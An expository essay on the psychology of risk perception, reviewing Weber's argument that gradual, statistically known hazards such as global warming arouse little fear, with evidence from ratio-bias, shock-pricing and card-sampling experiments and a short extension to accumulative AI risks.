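# Experiential and analytic risk processing, and why gradual hazards fail to frighten

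## Two ways of judging a risk, and what makes a hazard gradual

People judge danger in two ways. Experiential processing is fast and automatic, works by association and feeling, and learns from events a person has lived through. Analytic processing is slower and deliberate, and applies learned rules such as those of probability and arithmetic. A driver who once skidded on a wet bend slows down there the next time without thinking about accident rates, while an actuary who has never seen the bend can calculate the yearly cost of insurance claims from accidents there. The two kinds of judgment often agree, but several psychologists have argued that when they don't, feeling usually decides what people do.

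If people learn what to fear from experience, most will have met nothing to frighten them in a hazard that builds up slowly and shows mainly in statistics. Elke Weber, a psychologist then at Columbia University, made this argument about global warming in 2006. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) make a related argument about AI in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*. They argue that a focus on vivid catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic, may lead people to overlook harms that build up through everyday use. Whether the public is actually calm about those harms is a separate question, to be settled by surveys.

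### Feeling and calculation

Seymour Epstein (1994), in *Integration of the Cognitive and the Psychodynamic Unconscious*, set out a theory of personality in which two systems run side by side and influence each other. Epstein called them experiential and rational; the rational system is what Weber and others call analytic. Of the eleven contrasts Epstein listed between them, these matter most for risk:

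| | Experiential processing | Analytic processing |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Concrete images, metaphors and stories; past experience | Words, numbers and other abstract symbols |
| Speed | Reacts quickly, but changes slowly, through repeated or intense experience | Reacts slowly, but can change as fast as a person can think |
| Output | A feeling that seems true on its face | A conclusion that needs logic and evidence behind it |

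On Epstein's account, a person who meets something emotionally significant automatically searches memory for related events and the feelings that went with them. Unpleasant feelings then push the person toward actions that seem likely to prevent more of them. This process takes little effort, which is one reason Epstein treated it as the default. Most of it also happens outside awareness, so the person does not know there is anything to correct. By this reasoning, a danger the person has no bad memories of should arouse little unpleasant feeling.

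Much of Epstein's evidence comes from ordinary life. People who are afraid to fly, for example, often know that the fear is irrational but still drive long distances instead. Such examples show that people's feelings can conflict with their judgment, but they don't show that the mind has two separate systems, a claim that critics dispute. The argument about gradual hazards requires only that feeling and calculation respond to different things.

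Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001), in *Risk as Feelings*, turned that difference into a hypothesis about choice. The theory they were arguing with, expected utility, treats the value of a risky option as a weighted sum:

value = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

Here each p is the probability of an outcome x, and u(x) is how good or bad that outcome would be for the person choosing. Halving the probability of a disaster halves its weight in the sum. Emotions can enter the formula only as outcomes, such as the regret a person expects to feel afterwards. Loewenstein and colleagues were interested in the fear or dread a person feels while deciding. They argued that this feeling responds only weakly to probability and depends on things the formula leaves out: how vividly the person can picture the outcome, whether they have been through something like it, how soon it is due, and whether evolution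 has prepared humans to fear it. When feeling and calculation conflict, they wrote, feeling often drives behavior.

Some of their evidence comes from insurance. People who have been through a flood or an earthquake, or who know someone who has, are much more likely to buy insurance against one. The effect remains when researchers control for buyers' own estimates of the odds, so a higher estimate doesn't fully explain it. Weaker evidence comes from Ned Welch, one of the four authors, who offered students a dollar to tell a joke to their class a week later. When the day came, six of the nine who had agreed backed out, and none of the 49 who had refused changed their minds. This is consistent with fear growing as the moment approaches, but nine volunteers is a very small sample.

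Paul Slovic's "affect heuristic" is a closely related idea. Affect means the feeling of good or bad that a thing or prospect calls up. Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2007), in *The affect heuristic*, a chapter first published in 2002, propose that people carry images of things tagged with such feelings and consult the tags when making judgments. This is a mental short cut because consulting an overall impression is easier than weighing pros and cons. In one of their experiments, a gamble with 7 chances in 36 of winning $9 and otherwise nothing scored an average of 9.4 on a 20-point scale of attractiveness. Adding a loss of five cents on the other 29 chances made the gamble worse, but its score rose to 14.9. When 96 students chose between a gamble and a certain $2, a third of those offered the original gamble took it, compared with 61 percent of those offered the worse version.

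They argue that $9 is hard to feel anything about by itself but looks splendid next to a five-cent loss. A bare statistic about a slow hazard may have the same problem, because people understand the number but have no sense of whether it is a lot. Slovic and colleagues mostly treat affect as an aid to judgment, while Loewenstein and colleagues put more emphasis on cases where it pushes people away from what they think best.

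### Weber's argument about global warming

Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, combined these ideas to explain why citizens and officials worried less about the climate than climate scientists did. With one background fact made explicit, the argument runs:

1. Feelings such as fear and worry move people to protect themselves, and have much more influence on risky decisions than calculation has.
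2. Personal experience of harm produces these feelings more effectively than a statistical summary from experts does.
3. The strength of the feelings has little to do with the measured probability or size of the harm. It follows other features of the hazard.
4. Few people have noticed serious harm from global warming, most know it through statistics, and it lacks most of the features that frighten.

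Therefore, unless someone intervenes, global warming will cause little alarm, and people will give it too little attention and money.

In the early 2000s, few people in many regions had noticed serious harm, but that can change over time. Weber expected it to, and called the problem "ultimately self-corrective" because mounting damage would teach people to be afraid, though perhaps too late. She relied heavily on experiments with decks of cards to argue that experience influences people more than description does.

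To explain what frightens people, Weber drew on surveys in which Slovic and others asked people to judge many hazards. In the version she reproduced, 81 hazards and 15 characteristics reduce to two dimensions. The first is dread, which is high where people feel they have no control and the consequences could be catastrophic, as with nuclear fallout or nerve gas. The second is how unknown the hazard is, which depends on whether it is new and whether people can tell that they have been exposed. Someone who pictures warming as a gentle rise in temperature will see it as familiar and controllable, since, as Weber suggests, one could move from Miami to Vancouver. The comparison with warming is limited for a slow AI harm, which would presumably rank higher on the second dimension. It may inspire no dread, but it is new and hard to detect, and in Slovic's scheme that counts toward alarm.

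There is a gap in the reasoning, I think a reader is entitled to notice, between the two kinds of disagreement Weber describes.

In a phobia, a strong feeling overrides a calm calculation of the risk. With warming, people calculate that there is a danger but don't feel afraid, so there is no opposing feeling to override the calculation. To extend the argument from phobias to warming, Weber needs the stronger claim that calculation without feeling seldom moves anyone to act.

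The best support for it comes from the neurologist Antonio Damasio's patients with prefrontal cortex damage, whom Loewenstein and colleagues discuss. The patients played a card game in which the decks with the biggest prizes also held ruinous losses. They understood the game and wanted to win, yet they returned to the dangerous decks soon after a loss and often went bankrupt. Healthy players showed a change in skin conductance, a sign of arousal, just before a risky draw, but the patients did not. Understanding the risk without fearing it did not protect them, at least in a game designed to penalize risk-taking. Loewenstein and colleagues concede that such studies cannot prove cause, since the same injury may impair foresight in some other way.

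Fear can also discourage protective action. In a study they cite, visitors to a state fair who saw the most frightening films about lung cancer cut down on smoking but were less willing to have an X-ray. Weber says that worry may be necessary for protective action but is not sufficient.

### Gradual hazards and accumulative AI risk

A gradual hazard grows in small steps, does its damage after a delay, has no single event that marks its arrival, and can be detected only when someone looks at many cases together. Few hazards fully have all four properties.

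Greenhouse gas emissions are the obvious example of a hazard that builds in small steps, since no single emission matters much. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) compares them directly with AI. Li and colleagues imagine an AI harm to one person, who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is kind, plausible and within the rules, but over many sessions the person finds it harder to consider any other view. They offer this as an illustration, not as evidence that it happens.

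Smoking is a familiar example of delayed harm, because cancer can appear decades after the first cigarettes. Loss of privacy through AI can be delayed too. The details a person shares with an assistant for separate tasks may reveal little until somebody combines them much later.

Workers exposed to noisy machinery lose their hearing gradually, with no single event to mark the loss. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a gradual loss of human control that also has no defining event, and no single agent behind it. In this scenario, people lose their livelihoods and autonomy as AI displaces human labor.

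Some harms appear only in aggregate data. Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, can cause lung cancer, but a doctor cannot tell from one case that radon caused it; epidemiologists find the effect by comparing populations. Similarly, if many institutions rely on similar AI recommendations, a bias may affect thousands of decisions while each looks defensible. The same is true of climate. Weber (2010), in *What Shapes Perceptions of Climate Change?*, points out that climate is a statistical phenomenon, consisting of averages and ranges, while people experience weather.

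Accumulative AI risk is the risk of harm that develops through repeated or widespread use of AI rather than one decisive event. Kasirzadeh uses "accumulative" more narrowly, for a route to existential catastrophe in which smaller disruptions harm society and weaken its resilience long before some trigger causes an unrecoverable collapse. Most of the harms considered here are far milder. *Affective AI Safety* (2026), a taxonomy of emotional harms from AI, separates harms caused by a single reply from those that develop over many exchanges or long use, partly because timescale affects whether the person harmed can perceive the harm at all.

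Li and colleagues give three reasons why accumulative harms are hard to see. One concerns attention, since a slow drift, unlike a catastrophe, gives people no scene to picture. The other two don't depend on emotion. If a person grows lonelier while using a chatbot, the chatbot may be a cause of the loneliness or a response to it. Researchers also have to decide which outcome to measure, over how long, and against what baseline. Li and colleagues rightly say that such difficulties are not evidence that the harm is absent, but the difficulties do weaken the parallel with global warming. Weber could start from a danger that scientists had already measured and ask why people weren't more alarmed. For many accumulative AI harms, the measurement is still unsettled, and a person who feels no alarm may be responding sensibly to limited evidence.

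### Worry, salience and felt urgency

"Concern" covers several things that can change independently. Worry is the unease a person reports about a threat, as distinct from the probability they assign to it. Weber and Christopher Hsee asked people to price risky investments and to rate how worried they would be while waiting for the result. The prices changed with the probabilities, but the worry ratings barely did.

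Salience is how high an issue ranks among everything a person or a public is attending to. In a 2006 poll that Weber cites, 75 percent of Americans called global warming a very or somewhat serious problem, but Americans typically put it low or last when asked to rank it against other issues. To measure felt urgency, meaning worry strong enough to move a person to act soon, researchers have to look at what people do or what they would give up, because these answers don't measure it.

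Much of the dispute over Weber's argument depends on these distinctions. If people call a hazard serious but do nothing about it, a defender can say they never really felt the danger, while a critic can say they did worry and it made no difference. Deciding between these explanations requires measuring the feeling separately from the action.

Weber saw two problems with campaigners simply frightening people. More worry about one threat may leave less for others, which she called the finite pool of worry. She also described a single-action bias, in which people tend to take one precaution, feel relieved, and stop, even when more would help. Much of her evidence for both came from studies of farmers. Her full account makes four claims, any of which could be wrong even if the others are right: feelings override odds that a person knows, experience outweighs description, worry is finite, and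 people stop looking for further precautions after taking one.

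## Jelly beans and electric shocks as tests of feeling against known odds

An experimenter can test whether feelings override known odds by telling people the odds and watching what they do. Denes-Raj and Epstein (1994), in *Conflict Between Intuitive and Rational Processing*, did this with jelly beans, offering people a dollar each time they drew a red one.

### More red beans, worse odds

Players tried to draw a red jelly bean from one of two bowls. The small bowl held ten beans, one of them red, so it gave a 10 percent chance of winning. The large bowl held a hundred beans, of which between five and nine were red, so it had more winning beans but gave a smaller chance of winning. The experimenters told players the odds, so they didn't have to calculate them.

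*The Ratio Bias Phenomenon* (Lefebvre, Vieider and Villeval, 2009) reports that when the large bowl held nine red beans, 61 percent of players chose it in one experiment and 54 percent in another. When it held five, and so offered half the chance of the small bowl, 23 and 34 percent still chose it. Players said they knew the odds were against them but felt they had a better chance where there were more red beans. Ferreira and Garcia Marques (2006) compare this to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines still look unequal to a person who knows they are the same length.

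With a dollar at stake, a player who chose a nine-in-a-hundred chance over a one-in-ten chance gave up only a penny on average. Lefebvre and colleagues also object that experimenters in this line of research often told people to follow their gut feeling and watched them choose, which hints at the expected answer. Because the large bowl never offered the better odds, the experiments couldn't distinguish careless players from biased ones.

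Dale, Rudski and colleagues (2007), in *Innumeracy and incentives*, separated carelessness from bias by making the large urn the better choice half the time. They analyzed 162 people who each made 300 choices between two urns on a computer screen. People chose wrongly 41 percent of the time when the small urn was better and about 25 percent of the time when the large one was. So plain error probably accounts for much of the original result, though a preference for the larger number remains. Paying people for red marbles made them somewhat more accurate but did not measurably weaken that preference.

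Lefebvre and colleagues found a weaker effect. Of 166 people they tested in Rotterdam, 23 percent chose a nine-in-a-hundred chance over a one-in-ten chance. They then had 78 students in Lyon make 25 choices each and play one of them for a real prize of between €2 and €120. The students chose the large urn 7 percent of the time when it was the worse option, compared with about 10 percent for the small urn when that was worse. These results show no bias toward the large urn, and Lefebvre and colleagues call the whole effect an artifact.

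This is probably too strong. The Lyon students read descriptions of the urns but never saw them, and in Epstein's theory concrete images trigger experiential processing. Lefebvre and colleagues reply that other researchers have found large effects with written figures alone. *A methodological approach to ratio bias*, by Passerini, Macchi and Bagassi (2012), takes a middle position. Based on four experiments, it argues that the usual wording inflates the bias by inviting people to report a feeling, often without letting them answer that two equal chances are equal. *Factors influencing the ratio bias* (2018) still found a systematic preference for the larger numbers, which was distinct from indifference and more common when the probabilities were low.

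The feeling of having a better chance seems real, but how many people act on it depends heavily on the wording and the stakes. This is a problem for Weber's claim that feeling "usually prevails" when it disagrees with analysis. In Lyon, where money depended on the answer, it mostly did not. Weber's claim could still hold for gradual hazards, which may resemble the original game because each step does so little harm that nobody has much reason to overrule a feeling. This is plausible, but none of these experiments tested it, since none let small losses add up to a large one.

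### What people would pay to avoid a shock

In the bean game the feeling favored a particular bowl. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked how strongly people respond to probability at all when the outcome is one they dread. They had people imagine an experiment that carried some chance of a "short, painful, but not dangerous" electric shock, and say what they would pay to get out of it. Other people imagined a chance of losing $20. Some read that the chance was 1 percent, others that it was 99 percent. The median prices were:

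| Outcome to avoid | 1 percent chance | 99 percent chance | Increase in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 | 18 times |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 | 1.4 times |

A 99 percent chance of a shock is 99 times as large as a 1 percent chance. If people had paid in proportion to the probability, those willing to pay $10 to avoid a 99 percent chance would have paid about ten cents to avoid a 1 percent chance.

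Expected utility, the weighted sum in which a probability counts at face value, cannot easily accommodate this. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people actually choose, replaces each probability p with a decision weight w(p). A common version is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

When γ equals 1, the weight equals the probability. When γ is smaller, the curve rises steeply just above zero, flattens through the middle and rises steeply again near certainty. Rottenstreich and Hsee proposed that the curve bends more for outcomes that evoke strong feelings. Someone who imagines a shock reacts to the mental image, which is much the same whether the chance of a shock is 1 percent or 99 percent.

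The flat middle matters for a hazard whose probability rises gradually. Based on the medians, each added percentage point of risk raised the amount people would pay to avoid a shock by about three cents, compared with about 17 cents for the $20 penalty. If worry follows the same pattern as the shock prices, a person who learns that some yearly risk has gone from 5 percent to 6, and later to 8, will at no point become much more worried. Even when the risk reaches 60 percent, the person may be barely more willing to act than at the start. This is an extrapolation, because Rottenstreich and Hsee compared different groups of people and did not test how anyone responded as a probability rose.

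A bigger difficulty in applying the result to slow hazards is that the insensitivity to odds applies to outcomes people dread. People offered a lot to escape even a 1 percent chance of a shock, so Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, use the experiment to explain overreaction, such as costly precautions against terrorism. On Weber's account, global warming inspires little dread, so it should be closer to the $20 penalty, where people did attend to the odds.

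Sunstein and Zeckhauser describe a study by Peter Sandman and colleagues that compared responses to radon, which frightens few people, with responses to radiation from nuclear waste. A large difference in the probability of harm affected how people responded to radon but not to nuclear waste. When the odds and consequences were the same, people felt far more threatened by the waste and were more willing to act against it. People may therefore neglect a hazard that doesn't frighten them more because their concern starts low than because they fail to notice rising odds.

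Sunstein and Zeckhauser's own experiment on arsenic in drinking water complicates this a little. They asked Harvard law students how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk, and gave some of them a gruesome description of the cancer. Students given a plain description offered an average of $59 to remove a risk of one in a million and $241 to remove a risk of one in 100,000. With the gruesome description, the averages were $211 and $250. The gruesome description nearly erased the difference between the two offers, but even with the plain one, students offered only four times as much to remove a risk ten times as large. Some groups had fewer than 20 students, and the word "cancer" may be frightening by itself, as Sunstein and Zeckhauser acknowledge.

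Fear may also have less to do with the shock prices than it seems. *Valuing Money and Things* argues that a sum of money is easy to combine with a probability because both are numbers. One percent of $20 is 20 cents, but there is no obvious way to take 1 percent of a shock. If this is right, people may be insensitive to the probability of any harm without a natural unit, including harms they don't dread. The shock experiment would then be more relevant to slow hazards, but weaker evidence about feeling.

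### Attempts to repeat the result

The same 2001 paper reported a pleasant counterpart to the shock study, in which 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from a favorite movie star. When either prize was certain, 35 percent preferred the kiss, but 70 percent preferred it when each prize had only a 1 percent chance. This fits the idea that people give more weight to a small chance of something exciting than to the same chance of cash.

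Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment with 7,218 people in *Many Labs 2*. The kiss was preferred by 51 percent when it was certain and 47 percent when it was unlikely, a small difference in the opposite direction from the original. The standardized effect was −0.08, compared with 0.74 in the original study. The original result, from 40 people, was never strong evidence, and little of it seems to survive this replication.

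Klein and colleagues did not repeat the shock study, and a replication atlas from FORRT, a project on reproducible research, lists their study as the only replication of the 2001 paper. The shock prices have therefore not failed a direct test, but the failed replication should lower confidence in them too, because they come from the same paper and rest on the same idea about feeling. At least one other finding on affect has been replicated. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* reports two well-powered studies that reproduced an earlier finding that people who judge a technology riskier tend to judge it less beneficial. This supports a link between feeling and judgments of risk, but it provides little evidence about whether feeling makes people ignore odds they have just read.

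Berns, Capra and colleagues (2007) came closest to a test with real pain in *A shocking experiment*. They gave 37 people electric shocks to the foot, adjusted to what each person could bear. After 120 trials to learn what the shocks felt like, participants made 60 choices between a stronger shock at a lower probability and a weaker one at a higher probability. The median estimate of γ in the formula above was 0.685, almost identical to the 0.69 that Tversky and Kahneman had found for imaginary losses of money.

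With γ at 0.69, raising a probability fivefold, from one in six to five in six, roughly triples its weight. The response is less than proportional, but far stronger than in the imagined-shock study, where prices stayed flat. On the same curve, moving from 1 percent to 99 percent would multiply the weight by about 24. Berns and colleagues tested no probability below one in six, so their results don't cover the low odds at which people put a surprisingly high price on avoiding the imagined shock. Their participants also saw two options side by side, which makes a difference in odds easier to notice. People living with a slow hazard seldom get to compare this year's odds with those of ten years ago.

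Many slow hazards grow in size more than in probability, as more people fall ill or each of them loses a little more. Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004), in *Music, pandas, and muggers*, argue that the same insensitivity applies to size. They say that when people value something by calculation, the value keeps rising with the amount, but when they value it by feeling, they respond mainly to whether it is there at all.

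### Whether the mind has two systems

The findings so far concern what people choose and what they say they feel. Epstein and Weber explain them with two systems, one experiential and one analytic, each with its own set of properties. Weber also describes the experiential system as the older of the two in evolution and says humans share it with birds and insects.

David Melnikoff and John Bargh (2018), in *The Mythical Number Two*, argue that the properties used to separate two kinds of mental process don't reliably occur together. A process can be intentional or not, conscious or not, controllable or not, and effortful or not, which allows sixteen combinations. A theory with two kinds of process predicts that nearly all processes fall into two of them. A skilled typist, for example, means to type and can stop when she likes, which suggests deliberate processing, but typing takes her little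 effort and she may be unable to say which finger strikes which key. Melnikoff and Bargh point out that researchers had never shown that the properties occur together across mental processes in general, and that many known cases mix them.

Critics had made versions of this objection for years, and Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich (2013) had already answered them in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*. They distinguish the two types of processing only by working memory, the limited store in which people hold information while they use it, which Type 2 needs and Type 1 does not. Type 2 also allows people to reason about hypothetical situations without confusing them with the real one. They concede that speed, lack of awareness and reliance on experience are only typical of Type 1, so a slow or conscious example would not refute the theory. Evans and Stanovich prefer "types" to "systems"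 because many different processes can run without working memory.

This defense of the distinction works fairly well. It predicts, for example, that giving people something to memorize will interfere with their reasoning more than with their first impressions, which experimenters can test. It helps Weber less, because Weber's argument about global warming relies on the properties that Evans and Stanovich demote to correlates. Weber argues that the processing that frightens people is the same processing that learns from experience and cannot use statistics. If those properties only tend to go together, statistics might sometimes frighten people directly. For example, people can be badly scared when they work through their household accounts and find that the money will run out in March.

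Wim De Neys has revised the theory, concluding that practiced rules of logic and probability can become intuitive. In the older version, intuition supplies the biased answer and deliberation the correct one, which implies that people who reason well must first correct a wrong intuition. Bence Bago and De Neys tested this in *Fast Logic?* (2017) by asking people for two answers to each reasoning problem. People gave the first under time pressure while holding a pattern in memory, and the second after thinking for as long as they liked. Those whose second answer was correct had often been correct the first time. In *Advancing Theorizing About Fast-and-Slow Thinking* (2023), De Neys proposes that deliberation starts when two competing intuitions are about equally strong.

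This suggests another reading of the jelly-bean experiment. A player may sense equally quickly that nine red beans are more than one and that one in ten is better than nine in a hundred. The conflict players reported would then be between two intuitions, and explaining it would not require a separate rational system that gets overridden. Emotion need not be involved either, because counting winning beans may be easier than comparing proportions. The preference for the large urn shrank between the first and second halves of the 300 rounds that Dale and colleagues ran, which may be relevant, though their players did not become more accurate overall.

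### What the argument about gradual hazards needs

Much of Weber's argument does not depend on there being two systems. To show that worry is a poor guide to the size of a risk, researchers need only measure worry and stated odds separately and find that they diverge. For example, Weber cites evidence that reports of "mad cow disease" frighten people more than reports that use a scientific name for the same disorder. This result holds however many systems produced the fear. The claim that worry moves people to protect themselves does not require two systems either, because it concerns the effects of worry rather than its source.

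Other parts of the account need stronger assumptions. The claim that feeling usually overrides analysis assumes that the two produce separate outputs that can conflict. Weber also suggests that climate scientists are more alarmed than the public partly because their training leads them to rely more on analytic processing. This explanation assumes that analytic processing is distinct and that some people use it more than others, and it seems at odds with Weber's view that analysis alone rarely alarms anyone.

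The strongest claim is that a hazard known only through statistics will leave people calm unless someone makes it visceral. This assumes that fear and learning from experience belong to one system that numbers hardly affect. If De Neys is right that practice can turn a rule into an intuition, a scientist who has spent twenty years working with temperature records might feel alarm immediately at a new graph, without having lived through a flood or a drought.

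## Card decks and the difference between sampling a risk and reading its odds

Weber's case that experience frightens people more than statistics do rests largely on a card game. Weber, Shafir and Blais (2004) designed the game, described in *Predicting Risk Sensitivity in Humans and Lower Animals*, to put people in the position of a foraging animal, which has to learn what a food source is worth by visiting it. They gave 110 students at Ohio State University two decks of 50 cards, with a sum of money on each card, and didn't tell them what the decks held. The students turned over cards from either deck, putting each one back, until they felt they knew which deck was better. They then drew from that deck for a possible cash prize.

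Every card in one deck showed the same sum. The other deck mixed a larger sum with zeros, in proportions that gave both decks the same average. Another 55 students chose between the same decks without sampling, after seeing pie charts of the sums and their probabilities.

| Sure sum | Gamble (otherwise nothing) | Took the sure sum after sampling | Took the sure sum after reading the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
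| $1 | 10% chance of $10 | 68% | 40% |
| $3 | 50% chance of $6 | 39% | 25% |
| $9 | 90% chance of $10 | 24% | 72% |
| $1 | 50% chance of $2 | 58% | 24% |
| $6 | 50% chance of $12 | 42% | 45% |

The choice involving a sure $9 produced the biggest difference. The gamble's only drawback was a one-in-ten chance of getting nothing. Most people who read about that chance avoided the gamble, while most people who had sampled the cards accepted it. When the rare card was a $10 prize, sampling made people less interested in the gamble. In both cases, people who had sampled the cards gave the rare card less weight than people who had read the odds. Psychologists use the term "description-experience gap" for the difference between choices made from stated odds and choices made after sampling.

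Rare cards can't explain all the differences in the table, though. The choice between $1 and an even chance of $2 involves no rare outcome, yet the two groups differed by 34 percentage points, more than they did over the one-in-ten chance of $10.

These decks offered only gains, whereas a hazard threatens losses. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) reports a study of both, with 100 students in Haifa, Israel. Half read the odds, and the other half sampled outcomes by clicking two unmarked buttons on a screen. One problem, which resembled a decision about insurance, offered a choice between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10 percent chance of losing 32. Of the students who read the odds, 64 percent accepted the sure loss, compared with only 28 percent of those who sampled. Across six such problems the two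 groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points, although only 25 people in each group faced any one problem.

The gap is smaller in larger samples, but it remains. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people and measured the gap in two ways. The gap averaged 9.7 points when measured by how much more often people favored the rare outcome after reading about it, and 13.4 points when measured by how many choices matched the predictions of prospect theory, which gives rare outcomes extra weight. The gap was about 20 points when people chose between a sure thing and a gamble, but only about 7.5 when both options were gambles.

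That last difference matters for hazards because paying to remove a risk completely means accepting a sure cost in place of a gamble, while paying to reduce it, which is all that cutting emissions can do, means choosing between two gambles. The card-deck results may therefore apply less well to global warming than the dramatic example of the sure $9 suggests.

### How experience can hide a rare event

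The simplest explanation for the gap is that people who sample often never see the rare outcome. If it has probability p on each draw, and the draws are independent, the chance of missing it once is 1 − p. The chance of missing it n times in a row is therefore

(1 − p)^n

Someone who draws ten cards from the deck with a 90 percent chance of $10 has about a 35 percent chance (0.9^10) of never seeing a zero. To a person who sees no zeros, that deck seems to pay $10 every time and the other $9, so the $10 deck is the obvious choice. Weber and colleagues found that this accounts for much of what their students did. A simple learning model predicted that 51 percent would take the sure $9. When they added the assumption that 35 percent of people never saw a zero and all chose the $10 deck, the prediction fell to 34 percent, much closer to the actual 24 percent.

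The same formula applies to a disaster that has a 1 percent chance of happening each year. The chance of living through 30 years without one is 0.99^30, or about 74 percent, and a person would have to wait 69 years for an even chance of seeing one. Out of 1,000 people who each live with this risk for 30 years, about 740 will see no disaster, 224 will see one, and 36 will see more than one. Someone who has seen one disaster in 30 years might reasonably put the yearly risk at 3.3 percent, more than three times too high. The group's average estimate would be right, but most of its members, enough to win a vote, would think the risk was close to zero.

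This calculation assumes each person's luck is independent of everyone else's. A flood reaches everyone in a valley at once, so a whole town may be calm for decades and then become alarmed together.

The students in Haifa typically made about 15 draws, roughly seven from each button, and 78 percent of the samples contained the rare event less often than its probability implied. This strongly affected choices in the insurance-like problem. All 12 students who had seen the big loss less often than expected took the gamble. Of the 13 who had seen it at least as often as expected, only six did. The other seven, or 54 percent, accepted the sure loss, not far from the 64 percent among students who had read the odds.

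A second explanation is that recent outcomes count for more than old ones. A common rule for learning of this kind is

V(new) = V(old) + a(x − V(old))

V is how costly the hazard currently seems, x is what happened this time, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly new events replace old impressions. Suppose a flood does damage worth 100 and comes in 5 percent of years, so that the true average cost is 5 a year. A new resident reads this figure and starts with V at 5. If a is 0.2, a year without a flood changes V to 5 + 0.2(0 − 5), which is 4. Ten such years followed by a flood would give this sequence:

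| Year | What has happened | How costly flooding seems (V) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The resident reads the statistic | 5.0 |
| 1 | No flood | 4.0 |
| 5 | Still no flood | 1.6 |
| 10 | Still no flood | 0.5 |
| 11 | Flood | 20.4 |
| 14 | Three years without another | 10.5 |
| 18 | Seven years without another | 4.3 |

Just before the flood, the resident treats flooding as if it had a tenth of its actual cost. Just after, the resident treats it as if it had four times its actual cost, and seven years later underestimates it again. Weber describes the same pattern, in which people usually worry too little about a rare event but too much when one has just happened. The alarm may fade quickly outside the laboratory too. *The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact* (Barron, Leider and Stack, 2008) cites a review by Neil Weinstein, which found that traffic accidents had a surprisingly short-lived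 effect on victims' seat belt use.

Over a long enough period V averages exactly 5, so the rule does not favor calm overall. People who learn this way swing between neglect and alarm. They stay calm only if the hazard never produces a bad year or if they blame its bad years on something else. Weber similarly writes in a note that a hurricane would change how people see global warming only if they thought warming had caused it.

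A card player knows which deck each card came from, but with many gradual hazards, people would first have to work out that a loss came from the hazard. Olschewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Future of Decisions From Experience*, point out that researchers mostly study decisions from experience with a simplified task, in which people choose between two options after seeing samples of numbers.

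The recency effect itself is also in some doubt. Hertwig and colleagues split each student's draws into an early half and a late half. The early draws predicted 59 percent of final choices and the late ones 75 percent. But when Wulff and colleagues pooled many experiments, they found that late draws predicted choices better than early ones only when people decided for themselves when to stop sampling, not when the experimenter fixed the number of draws. People may stop once they see a draw that decides their choice, which would make their last few draws look unusually influential.

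Residents of a flood plain can't stop the years from passing, so they are more like the participants who showed no recency effect. But those experiments lasted minutes, and people may forget a flood over twenty years for reasons a short session can't reveal. The argument that people miss rare events altogether is stronger, because it depends only on the arithmetic of small samples.

### Whether the gap is only a sampling error

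Fox and Hadar objected in 2006 that if missed cards explain so much of the gap, it may have little to do with psychology. A student who has seen ten $10 cards and no zeros is right, on that evidence, to choose the $10 deck. Barron and Ursino replied in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (2013) that people give rare events too little weight even when sampling error cannot be the reason.

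To test this, researchers have tried to give both groups the same information. Some made people take a hundred draws, so that the frequencies they saw came close to the true odds. Others took the frequencies one person had seen and presented them to someone else as stated odds. Wulff and colleagues reviewed experiments of both kinds and found an average gap of 14.8 points, with individual results ranging from 3.5 to 26.1.

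The two studies that passed one person's sample to another found gaps of only 4.8 and 10 points, but a flaw in the method weakens this evidence for the objection. If the first person never saw the rare prize, the second may have to choose between a certain 3 and a certain 0. Everyone chooses the 3, so the two groups agree regardless of how they weigh rare events.

Wulff and colleagues avoided this by searching their data for choices in which the frequencies people had seen happened to be within a tenth of the true probabilities, and found 3,681. A gap remained overall, and it appeared in five of the six problems with enough data to examine separately. They concluded that sampling error is the largest cause of the gap but not the only one.

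It is unclear what else causes the difference. One possibility is that people give too little weight even to rare events they have seen, but analyses disagree on whether they do. Among those that Wulff and colleagues collected, 12 found too little weight and 14 found too much. Differences in method and in the choices offered probably explain much of the disagreement, but the results give little support to a general rule that people underweight rare harms they have experienced.

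Both explanations predict that a person who has never experienced a disaster will be calm, but they have different implications for what might change that person's mind. If the calm comes from missing evidence, accurate statistics should correct it, at least among people who trust them. Better numbers alone will not be enough if people discount rare events even when they have the right frequencies.

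### Doctors, parents and a conflict between two claims

Hertwig and colleagues illustrated the gap with a disagreement about vaccination, and Weber used the same example. Parents who look up the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough can read that up to 1 child in 1,000 develops a high fever afterward and about 1 in 14,000 has a seizure. Weber writes that a growing number of parents who read this decide not to vaccinate. Doctors have the same figures, but they have also vaccinated many children and rarely seen anything go wrong. They tend to recommend the vaccine strongly.

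Never having seen a case explains doctors' calm about seizures better than their calm about fevers. A doctor who has vaccinated 5,000 children has about a 70 percent chance of never having seen a seizure follow. If fevers really occur at a rate of 1 in 1,000, the same doctor has less than a 1 percent chance of never having seen one. The doctor's calm about fever would then have to come from the thousands of uneventful vaccinations that surround the few bad ones, as Weber suggests.

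The example is only an illustration, since neither paper measured what doctors and parents felt. Weber also acknowledges that doctors have other reasons to favor vaccination, such as its benefit to public health.

It is also hard to reconcile with her argument about the climate. In the vaccination example, people who know the risk through statistics are frightened, and people with experience are calm. But people are supposed to be calm about global warming because they know the risk mainly through statistics. If stated odds lead people to overweight rare events, a report that gives a small chance of climate catastrophe should alarm its readers more than the odds warrant.

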